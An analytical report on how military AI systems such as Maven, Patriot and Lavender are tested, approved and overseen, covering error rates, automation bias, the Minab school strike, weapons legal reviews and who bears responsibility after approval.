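The buyers of a weapon may also resist the test most likely to expose its flaws. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, gives the example of the Bradley, an armoured infantry carrier. James Burton, an Air Force colonel, struggled for years to persuade the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at a Bradley loaded with fuel and ammunition, as it would be in combat. No law then required such a test. The managers of an AI programme could avoid a hard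 test less visibly, for example by leaving snowy conditions out of the test set, and only a tester with access to the data would notice.

Independent testers also need to be senior enough, because a programme office can probably ignore a junior official's objection more easily, even if the evidence is the same. DOT&E's deputy directors used to rank roughly with a two-star general. The reorganisation abolished those posts and gave the deputies' duties to lower-ranking action officers who supervise nobody. The director told GAO that he was trying to give the new deputies more senior positions.

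DOT&E's review duplicates the services' work only if it finds little that they miss. Suppose a service's testers miss 20 of every 100 serious faults and DOT&E would catch half of those. Without DOT&E, 20 faults would reach the troops instead of 10. If DOT&E's officers only reread the service's report, they would catch almost none of the 20. There appear to be no public figures on how many missed faults DOT&E catches, and the lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August were still asking what analysis had supported the cuts.

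The two sides are partly arguing about different reviews. The evidence that reviews duplicate each other is strongest for network security, but the cuts fell on the people who judge whether weapons work. How much is lost by waiting also depends on how well the system works, as with new language models. The argument against delay is strong for a detector that prompts analysts, but if a detector sends alarms directly to a gun, each month of early use could also mean mistaken strikes on water tankers.

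### Testing sooner with independent testers

GAO's December 2025 report proposes ways to speed up testing without reducing it. It compares the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in short repeated cycles and keep asking users for feedback. The companies also use "digital twins", detailed computer models of a product that engineers update as the design changes. The Army could build on work by its test command, which has modelled its vehicle ranges digitally and can simulate weather that isn't present on the day of a trial.

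In the gearbox example, the squadron discovered the three-week wait for spares only after the developer had met the contract. If an operational tester had helped write the requirements, someone would probably have asked how long a spare takes to arrive. Before anyone trained a model, the army could then have required an earlier warning.

GAO found parts of these practices in the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases, but the practices were largely missing from the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons. GAO also reviewed documents from eight programmes and found no evidence that officials had used the practices. It made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but had addressed none of the 13, according to the August letter.

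In November 2025, Hegseth also ordered the department to modernise its test facilities, simplify testing requirements and reduce test oversight. The first two changes could fit GAO's approach, but GAO didn't assess the order, which came after GAO had sent its draft report to the Pentagon.

CNAS makes compatible proposals in its March 2025 report. It wants operators to work with developers early, when changes are cheapest, and programmes to share validated simulators instead of each building its own. It proposes that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI that is hard to assure, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI". CNAS also wants the Pentagon to turn principles such as "equitable" into measures that testers can use. For the launcher detector, one such measure might be a maximum false-alarm rate for water tankers, which would be quicker to check and harder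 to evade than a general promise of fairness.

Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers rely on individual programmes to pay for digital tools, so testers may go without them when a programme's budget is small. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent AI testing at universities and federally funded research centres, partly outside the Pentagon. These centres would compare models with human analysts on classified data and repeat the tests for each new version. Testers would then have a budget that the programme under test doesn't control. However, the centres would need cleared staff, and Kane and Chaudhry say a clearance alone takes most of a year.

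Early involvement can also weaken a tester's independence, since someone who helped shape a system may be reluctant to fail it. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by having the services' testers join at the start and leaving the final judgement to DOT&E officers who had no part in the design. DOT&E could follow the test data as they arrived, so that its review needn't add months at the end. This seems better than either a long review after development or no outside review, but it requires DOT&E to have enough officers who understand AI. DOT&E was still working out how many staff it needed when GAO published its June report.

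## How have fielded systems performed against their tests?

Armed forces seldom publish an AI system's test results, and even less often its error rate in combat. No public case appears to give both for the same system. Most evidence comes from scores that officials gave to journalists and from investigations after a system or its users made a fatal mistake.

### Maven's accuracy

Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Bloomberg published these figures in 2024. Military Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven's accuracy was below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

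Other Maven scores come from earlier years. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes a trial in which the software recognised people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy after a week in combat. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, compares two theatres.

| Setting | Reported success |
|---|---|
| First combat trials, after a week | About 80% |
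| Afghanistan | 70% |
| Philippines | 30% |
| 18th Airborne Corps evaluations, 2024 | About 60% |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, 2024 | Below 30% |

These scores don't form a trend, because the models, sensors and objects differed. It is also unclear what "success" means. It could mean recall or precision, and in the field the launcher detector had 90 per cent recall but only 15 per cent precision.

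The drop in the Philippines is easier to interpret. People there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, so the models may have relied on the background, as the radar models trained on MSTAR did. But jungle also hides people, and the review doesn't report how well human analysts did on the same footage. In Ukraine the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

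Maven's models had no formal performance requirements, so their results in the field can't be compared with a required score. According to the National Academies, the Air Force added Maven's capabilities to major systems already in service, outside the usual acquisition process. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the project still narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen in 2021–22 for use in Ukraine. Long after that deployment, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. Over 500 square kilometres, someone would have to dismiss 5,000 false detections. The review gives no matching count of correct detections, so Maven's precision remains unknown.

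The comparison with human analysts also leaves out speed. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. This was a single incident, and the team already knew the shepherd was there. But suppose a set of images contains 1,000 vehicles and analysts have time to examine only a quarter of it. If they found 84 per cent of the vehicles in that quarter, they would find 210, while software that examined the whole set and found 60 per cent would find 600.

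No newer accuracy figures appear to be public. CSET's 2024 study *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises, but leaves out details of the system because the system is in operational use. The models have probably changed a good deal since 2024, so the old scores are weak evidence about the version that American forces used in Iran.

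### Two faults that tests caught

The US Air Force found a serious fault in an experimental target-recognition program before fielding it. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in 2021, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a second sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, but its average confidence was still about 90 per cent.

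Armies often use the confidence score to decide which outputs a person should check. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. An analyst who trusted this program's scores would expect 10 wrong answers in every 100, but would get 75. Raising the alarm threshold would not have helped much, because the wrong answers also had high scores.

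Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. But the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the public account can't show how much of the drop came from the angle. Testers would have to change one at a time to separate the causes. Simpson also didn't say how many trials were run. The test was still useful because the Air Force learned about the weakness in an experiment rather than during a strike.

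An Air Force exercise called DASH-2 revealed a different problem in software that writes battle plans. Human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, making them about 400 times as fast per plan. But Breaking Defense reported that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. If an officer needed five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, and the software would lose its speed advantage unless the officer could stop at the first one that would work.

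### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Patriot classified aircraft and missiles using rules written by programmers, not machine learning. Kane and Chaudhry note that it was a mature weapon that had been tested for decades. It also ran in a largely automatic mode, which led its operators to trust all of its output.

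A Defense Science Board task force reviewed the Patriot's record after the war and judged all nine of its engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles successful or probably successful, so the system did its main job well. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny rate of misidentification could kill coalition aircrew.

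Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Testers would have needed about 60,000 independent friendly flights without an error to show beforehand, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was no higher. Many sorties never came within reach of a Patriot, so the rate for those that did must have been higher, but it would still have been hard to measure on a test range.

More trials of the same kind might not have found the fault. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, using criteria that were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed as well. Testers who always gave friendly aircraft a working signal would not have seen this combination. The task force found that operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions stopped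 holding.

The Patriot case is good evidence that long testing can miss a rare and fatal combination of conditions. It is much weaker evidence of how often a modern machine-learning model will fail. Patriot operators also had only seconds to decide how to respond to a possible missile, unlike an analyst reviewing photographs.

### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to a 2024 +972 Magazine investigation that cited anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers estimated that 10 per cent of the names were wrong and described reviews of about 20 seconds before an attack.

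In its reply to the reporting, the Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The reply doesn't give an alternative error rate, and no outside body appears to have checked the officers' figure.

The magazine reported that the 10 per cent came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would be on it by mistake. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the range would be about 2,400 to 5,000 people. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so these figures are not counts of civilians killed.

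If the officers' figure is right, Lavender's precision would be 90 per cent. Its false-alarm rate would be below 0.2 per cent, because Gaza had roughly 2.2 million people.

Other sources of uncertainty probably matter more than sampling error. Officers told the magazine that the number of names rose and fell with how broadly the army defined a militant. A broader definition brings in more people with weak links to an armed group, so an error rate measured under one definition doesn't apply to another. The people who checked the sample may also have relied on the same intelligence as the system and repeated some of its mistakes.

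Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. At ten minutes per name, it would take more than 6,000 hours. According to the officers, reviewers mainly confirmed that the target was a man. This would catch a woman whom the system had flagged by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name. If the officers' account is accurate, nearly all of the system's errors about men would have passed the review.

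### AI in the Iran campaign

The United States used the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance as forces planned the campaign. The AI tools also helped evaluate strikes afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, citing a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief, reports that Maven also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and drew up options for the attack.

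Kane and Chaudhry put the campaign at roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The first day's pace averages about one target every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing them. The Israeli army has said that the two countries spent thousands of hours identifying sites before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American operation, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

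No error rate for the campaign is public. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems largely performed their tasks as programmed. That claim concerns verification and leaves validation open. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A system could do that even if a sizeable share of its suggestions were wrong.

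### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian sources have given death tolls from 156 to 182.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian naval base. The Washington Post found from satellite images that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. But the building was on an American target list. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the list identified it as a factory.

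Most of the known failures involve old information. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that the military's preliminary inquiry found US Central Command had built the strike's coordinates from outdated material supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays this finding from the Los Angeles Times, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its replacement is years late.

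The Pentagon's target-development platform also contained general alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but three sources told CNN that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). American procedure includes an optional vetting step to check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that it was unclear whether anyone had started it for the school.

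AI's role is much less certain. Maven ranked targets for the campaign, but no public evidence shows whether it suggested or ranked this building. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on an older list. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and the newspaper's sources did not know whether the school was among them. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise how the Pentagon tests AI, conclude that the evidence so far points to failures in the wider targeting system rather than a discrete AI error.

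AI could still have contributed indirectly, because software that lets a headquarters strike far more targets in a day leaves analysts with more old records to check in the same time. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received a fresh review because of the campaign's speed and scale. That is plausible, but commanders could have ordered the same rush without AI, and the available evidence can't show how much difference the software made.

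The official findings could help settle this. Investigators gave Central Command their report in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by early July, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. No one had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment either, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, but another person familiar with the case disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead at once. The Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final public account more than 120 days after the strike. In September, the UN mission reported possible war crimes, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

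Testing an image detector would probably not have prevented this strike, because a detector can recognise a building correctly even when the database lists the wrong use for it. Testers would have had to examine the whole process, including the database, the alerts and the officers. For example, they could plant records of 100 buildings that had changed use and count how many ended up on the approved list. If the software raised an alert on 95 of them and officers overrode 60 of the alerts, 65 buildings would end up on the list, although counting only the alerts would make the process look 95 per cent reliable.

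### Automation bias

Officers in Minab reportedly dismissed correct warnings, while the Patriot crews accepted an incorrect classification. Automation bias explains only the second kind of mistake, but both affect whether a model error measured in testing leads to an error in the field.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect in a 1999 experiment with 80 students. The students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The aid was usually right, but the researchers made it miss some events and give wrong instructions for others. They told the students that the gauges were always accurate.

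The aid was fairly reliable, but students who used it responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. The participants were students with brief training, so these percentages don't transfer directly to soldiers. But if analysts accepted 65 per cent of the launcher detector's 4,950 false alarms, they would report about 3,200 vehicles by mistake, instead of the 495 in the earlier example.

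Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later studied a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and let them change their answers after seeing it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse, although the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

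A good model can also go unused because people trust it too little. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help with the flight, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

How well human approval works as a safeguard is therefore unknown until someone measures it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Kane and Chaudhry want experiments that measure how closely operators check AI output at the pace of real operations. Reviewers who catch half the errors when they have ten minutes for each target may catch far fewer in 20 seconds.

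## What does an approval certify?

A unit that receives the launcher detector may hear only that the detector has "approval". Armed forces use that word for at least six kinds of permission, and a system can have several of them before anyone has measured how often it is wrong.

| Permission | Question | Who answers | Can it block fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate (US) | Would the software put the network at too much cybersecurity risk? | The official who accepts that risk | Yes, on that network |
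| Operational test report (US) | Can typical users do the mission with the system in realistic conditions? | The service's test agency, plus DOT&E if it oversees the programme | A missing report can hold up a major programme, but a bad one can't by itself |
| Safety certification | Are the risks of accidental harm tolerable? | The service's safety authorities, using the programme's evidence | Yes, often by stopping the operational test first |
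| Legal review of a weapon | Would international law prohibit its normal use, in some or all circumstances? | Government lawyers | Yes, under US policy |
| Senior review of an autonomous weapon (US) | Do the design and the test results meet the conditions of Directive 3000.09? | Three senior Pentagon officials | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary waives it |
| Ethical-risk acceptance (UK) | Is the remaining risk of harm acceptable for this use? | An official or minister, depending on the risk rating | Yes |

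Of the six, only the operational test report is mainly about how well the system does its job. It is also the only one in which a bad result can't stop fielding.

### Security and safety

A detector could get an authority to operate even if it missed half of all launchers, and could be refused one, even if it was accurate, because an intruder could use it to enter the network.

The security review also examines one fixed configuration. If it takes 15 months and the developer releases a version every three months, five newer versions will have come out by the time permission is granted. Kane and Chaudhry point to the Pentagon's Software Fast Track initiative, which favours continuous monitoring over a single check. Continuous monitoring could keep the permission up to date, but it would still provide no information about launchers the system misses.

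Safety certification deals with accidental harm, such as a driverless truck running over a soldier. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in the training data, and to cover them in the safety case for the wider system. Its safety standard defines "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", so a system that meets it may still hurt someone. The launcher detector only puts alarms on a screen, so assessors would find its danger only if they traced how an alarm could lead to artillery fire.

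### What a sound approval asserts

A commander needs to know exactly what the officials approved. For the launcher detector, a sound approval might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 1.0, with the alarm threshold at 0.5 |
| Configuration | Images from the army's current drone camera, processed on its standard ground computer |
| Required performance | Finds at least 90% of launchers in desert and flags at most 7% of photographs without one |
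| Results and data | Found 760 of 800 desert launchers and flagged 50 of 1,000 other photographs in the independent test set |
| Use and operating envelope | Prompting analysts, over desert, in daylight |
| Residual risk | A named brigadier accepts that the detector flags 40% of tanker lorries, provided that analysts check every alarm |

The version number matters because engineers may retrain a model during a trial. Suppose the first version finds 420 of 500 launchers, or 84 per cent, and the retrained version finds 480 of another 500, or 96 per cent. The combined rate of 90 per cent describes neither version. The Department of Defense therefore requires operational test plans to state when and how often developers train the models, including during the test, and to track changes to the models and data.

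The brigadier's acceptance depends on the analysts checking the alarms. In the earlier example, they passed on 495 of the 4,950 false alarms in every 100,000 photographs. If a staff shortage let half of the alarms through unchecked, the unit would pass on about 2,700 false alarms. Nobody would have accepted that risk, even though the detector would be working as it did in the test.

### What an approval leaves out

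An approved system can still make mistakes. The Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour from AI, even inside its operating envelope, and Dstl distinguishes assurance, which provides confidence, from a guarantee. At the recall measured in the test, the detector would miss about 50 of every 1,000 launchers in the desert. One missed launcher is therefore no evidence that the approval was unsound, but 200 misses in 1,000 would be.

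The approval also does not cover later versions, other theatres, new uses, or equal treatment of any group that testers never scored. If testers had only 20 independent photographs of ambulances and the detector made no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate would still be about 14 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent that 300 photographs supported. If the test set contained no fire engines, the bound for them would be 100 per cent, and the detector might flag every one and still meet its overall limit. Readers could notice such gaps if the approval listed the subgroups and the number of photographs of each.

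An approval also cannot settle whether a particular strike is lawful. The detector might correctly find a launcher parked beside a crowded clinic, but whether the army may attack the launcher depends on the expected harm to civilians and the military advantage at that moment. According to Kane and Chaudhry, American targeting doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage and a legal review before a commander approves a strike.

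The intelligence fed into a system can also be wrong. The school in Minab was reportedly on the American target list as a factory. A missile that passes every test and hits exactly where its crew aimed can still hit the wrong building.

### What lawyers review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States is not a party, but its own policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. In Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough list the three main questions:

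- Does the weapon's design cause unnecessary suffering?
- Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
- Does it belong to a prohibited category?

Lawyers also consider how the force plans to use the weapon, and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

The ICRC explains that a weapon can pass review for one use and fail for another. Reviewers have to consider its normal or expected use but don't have to foresee every misuse. Suppose the launcher detector chose targets for a gun by itself. A lawyer might approve the gun for an evacuated area with no civilian traffic, where the detector's false alarms on tanker lorries might never matter. The lawyer might still reject it for a supply road, where it could fire at two of every five tankers that passed.

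The person holding a rifle has to tell soldiers from civilians, so a legal review of the rifle doesn't cover that task. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the task, so its review has to cover it, and lawyers need test results to judge how well the weapon performs. They have no agreed standard of accuracy to apply. Some commentators want the weapon to do at least as well as a trained person, while others would set the required reliability according to the consequences of failure. SIPRI warns that testing such weapons for a legal review takes considerable money and technical expertise. Only a handful of states are known to conduct weapons reviews.

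It is also unclear whether a detector that only advises analysts needs a review, because the treaty doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method". The detector injures nobody by itself, and a commander still has to apply the law to each strike. But the detector influences what the army attacks, and lawyers who reviewed only the artillery would not examine it. A review seems worthwhile whenever a system's output regularly leads to attacks, even if the treaty doesn't clearly require one.

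### Does retraining make a new weapon?

At a symposium in May 2025, McKee, Colclough and other specialists discussed a case in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks, so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognised them. Engineers could retrain the weapon within hours, but the participants had to consider whether lawyers would then need to review it again.

On one view, a modified weapon needs a new review if the change alters what it does. Belgium reviews weapons it already owns if a modification, such as an added accessory, alters their function, according to a Belgian officer, Lieutenant Van Hoofstat, in an account published by the ICRC (2016). Under US Army rules, according to McKee and Colclough, the original legal opinion becomes invalid when soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects. Teaching a weapon to recognise a new kind of target arguably changes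 its function more than many accessories do.

The other answer is that a retrained weapon isn't a new weapon if the retraining only helps it do the same job within the same legal limits. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, would accept a system that learned to recognise civilians more reliably, but not one that learned to loosen limits that were based on targeting law. By similar reasoning, a weapon that learned to aim ahead of a moving vehicle would need no new review, but one that learned to fire closer to civilians would.

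Boothby's distinction is sensible, but engineers can't apply it just by knowing what they meant to improve. When developers retrained the launcher detector for snow, its false alarms on buses rose from 2 to 10 per cent. Testers therefore have to measure the effects of retraining before anyone can decide whether it needs a legal review.

McKee and Colclough do not settle when retraining requires a new review, but argue that the Army's system is too slow because it sends reviews to one headquarters office. They propose letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, creating a fast-track board at headquarters, or having headquarters review the basic weapon and lawyers in the theatre review its modifications.

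The last proposal seems the most promising if headquarters sets limits in advance. For example, headquarters might approve the weapon on condition that it mistakes fewer than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. A lawyer in the theatre could then clear the tyre update the same day if the new version raised no false alarms on 300 independent photographs of civilian vehicles. The photographs should include lorries carrying tyres, which the new version is especially likely to confuse with disguised tanks. Lawyers in the theatre work beside the commanders who want the update, so headquarters should check some of the lawyers' decisions afterwards.

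Weapons that keep learning in the field are harder to review. Vestner and Rossi (2021) describe a proposal to certify such a weapon for a limited set of situations and then monitor it continuously. But a legal review is meant to prevent unlawful use, and a monitored weapon could still operate for weeks in ways no lawyer had examined. Reviewers could try to assess in advance everything the weapon might learn before the next review, but this would require strict limits on its learning. If 200 weapons each learned from their own experience, the army might end up with 200 different weapons to review. Switching off learning in the field and retraining all the weapons together would be simpler.

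The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, says that countries "should" review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The tyre update would probably qualify, since its purpose is to change how the weapon identifies tanks.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in a January consultation objected to treating legal reviews and testing as recommendations. In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that Article 36 already legally requires weapons reviews.

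The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair said at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report apparently uses "must" for legal reviews. But Turkey, which is also not a party to Additional Protocol I, declared that the word adds no obligations beyond those each state already has, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The United States and Russia opposed negotiating a treaty and kept a UN conference from agreeing to it in November, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). For now, each state largely decides for itself when retraining calls for another legal review.

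### Can one body's approval serve another?

If the British Army bought the launcher detector from the United States, it could reuse much of the American test evidence, but a British official would still have to accept the risk.

Suppose American testers got no false alarms on 300 independent photographs of ambulances marked with a red cross. If the British Army expected to meet ambulances marked with a red crescent, it would need to test the system on those separately. It could still rely on the American result for red-cross ambulances, provided it used the same version, camera and computer in similar conditions.

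A certificate would be much less useful without the test report. Under the Ministry of Defence's rules, the person responsible for the risk must have enough information about an existing model, including its assumptions, known errors and operating envelope, to understand the danger of reusing it. The American army might hesitate to share a list of its detector's weaknesses, even with an ally. But SIPRI considers the high cost of testing a strong incentive for states to share information about weapons reviews.

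Legal approval transfers least well between countries, because each country has to apply the rules that bind it. Britain has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions and the United States has not, so an American lawyer could approve a weapon that Britain is not allowed to use.

The value of NATO's planned certification standard would depend on what it certified. Dstl distinguishes confidence based on how a company develops its products from confidence based on testing the product itself. A supplier's accreditation and track record provide only limited assurance, because a company with excellent procedures can still sell a detector that nobody has tested in the buyer's terrain.

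The Ministry of Defence wants as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops, and warns that its teams may have to fill gaps in a supplier's evidence. If a supplier builds on someone else's software, it must explain why this doesn't undermine confidence in the result. The ministry also tells teams to check whether foreign export controls would prevent Britain from modifying the system. Otherwise, the army might discover that its detector flags Red Crescent ambulances and have no right to retrain it.

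### Who is responsible after approval?

Dstl observes that a person who deliberately uses a system to harm others can be held responsible, but that responsibility is harder to trace when an autonomous system causes the same harm without its operator intending it. An approval can make responsibility even harder to trace, because the developer can argue that the army accepted the risk, the approving official can argue that the unit misused the system, and the commander can argue that the system was approved.

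The UN experts' draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which doesn't settle how to divide it among people. The Ministry of Defence requires its organisations to identify who is responsible for each factor in an outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. The organisations must also state who is ultimately accountable for each agreed use. The ministry doesn't place all responsibility on the operator.

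Records of this kind would help investigators if artillery hit a water tanker after a false alarm:

| What investigators find | Who seems mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| The developer hid poor results on tankers | The developer |
| The official knew about the 40% false-alarm rate but required no safeguard | The approving official |
| The approval required a check, but the commander ordered the unit to skip it | The commander |
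| Someone installed an untested version | Whoever installed it or allowed it |
| Everyone followed the approval, and the analyst made a reasonable mistake | Perhaps no individual, although the state still answers for its forces |

A court might divide responsibility differently. An approval is no defence for an unlawful attack, since the people planning an attack must still do everything feasible to verify the target. But the approval could be evidence of what a commander knew about the detector's weaknesses.

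An approval "for operational use" makes it easy to shift blame, because nobody can tell what the official accepted or what the commander had to do. A precise approval makes responsibility harder to shift, but blame can still fall on the analyst who clicked "accept". To prevent that, the approval should state how long analysts spent on each alarm in the tests. If they spent two minutes on each, checking 5,850 alarms would take 195 hours. A commander who allowed only 33 hours would give them about 20 seconds per alarm, and should bear much of the responsibility for the mistakes they missed.
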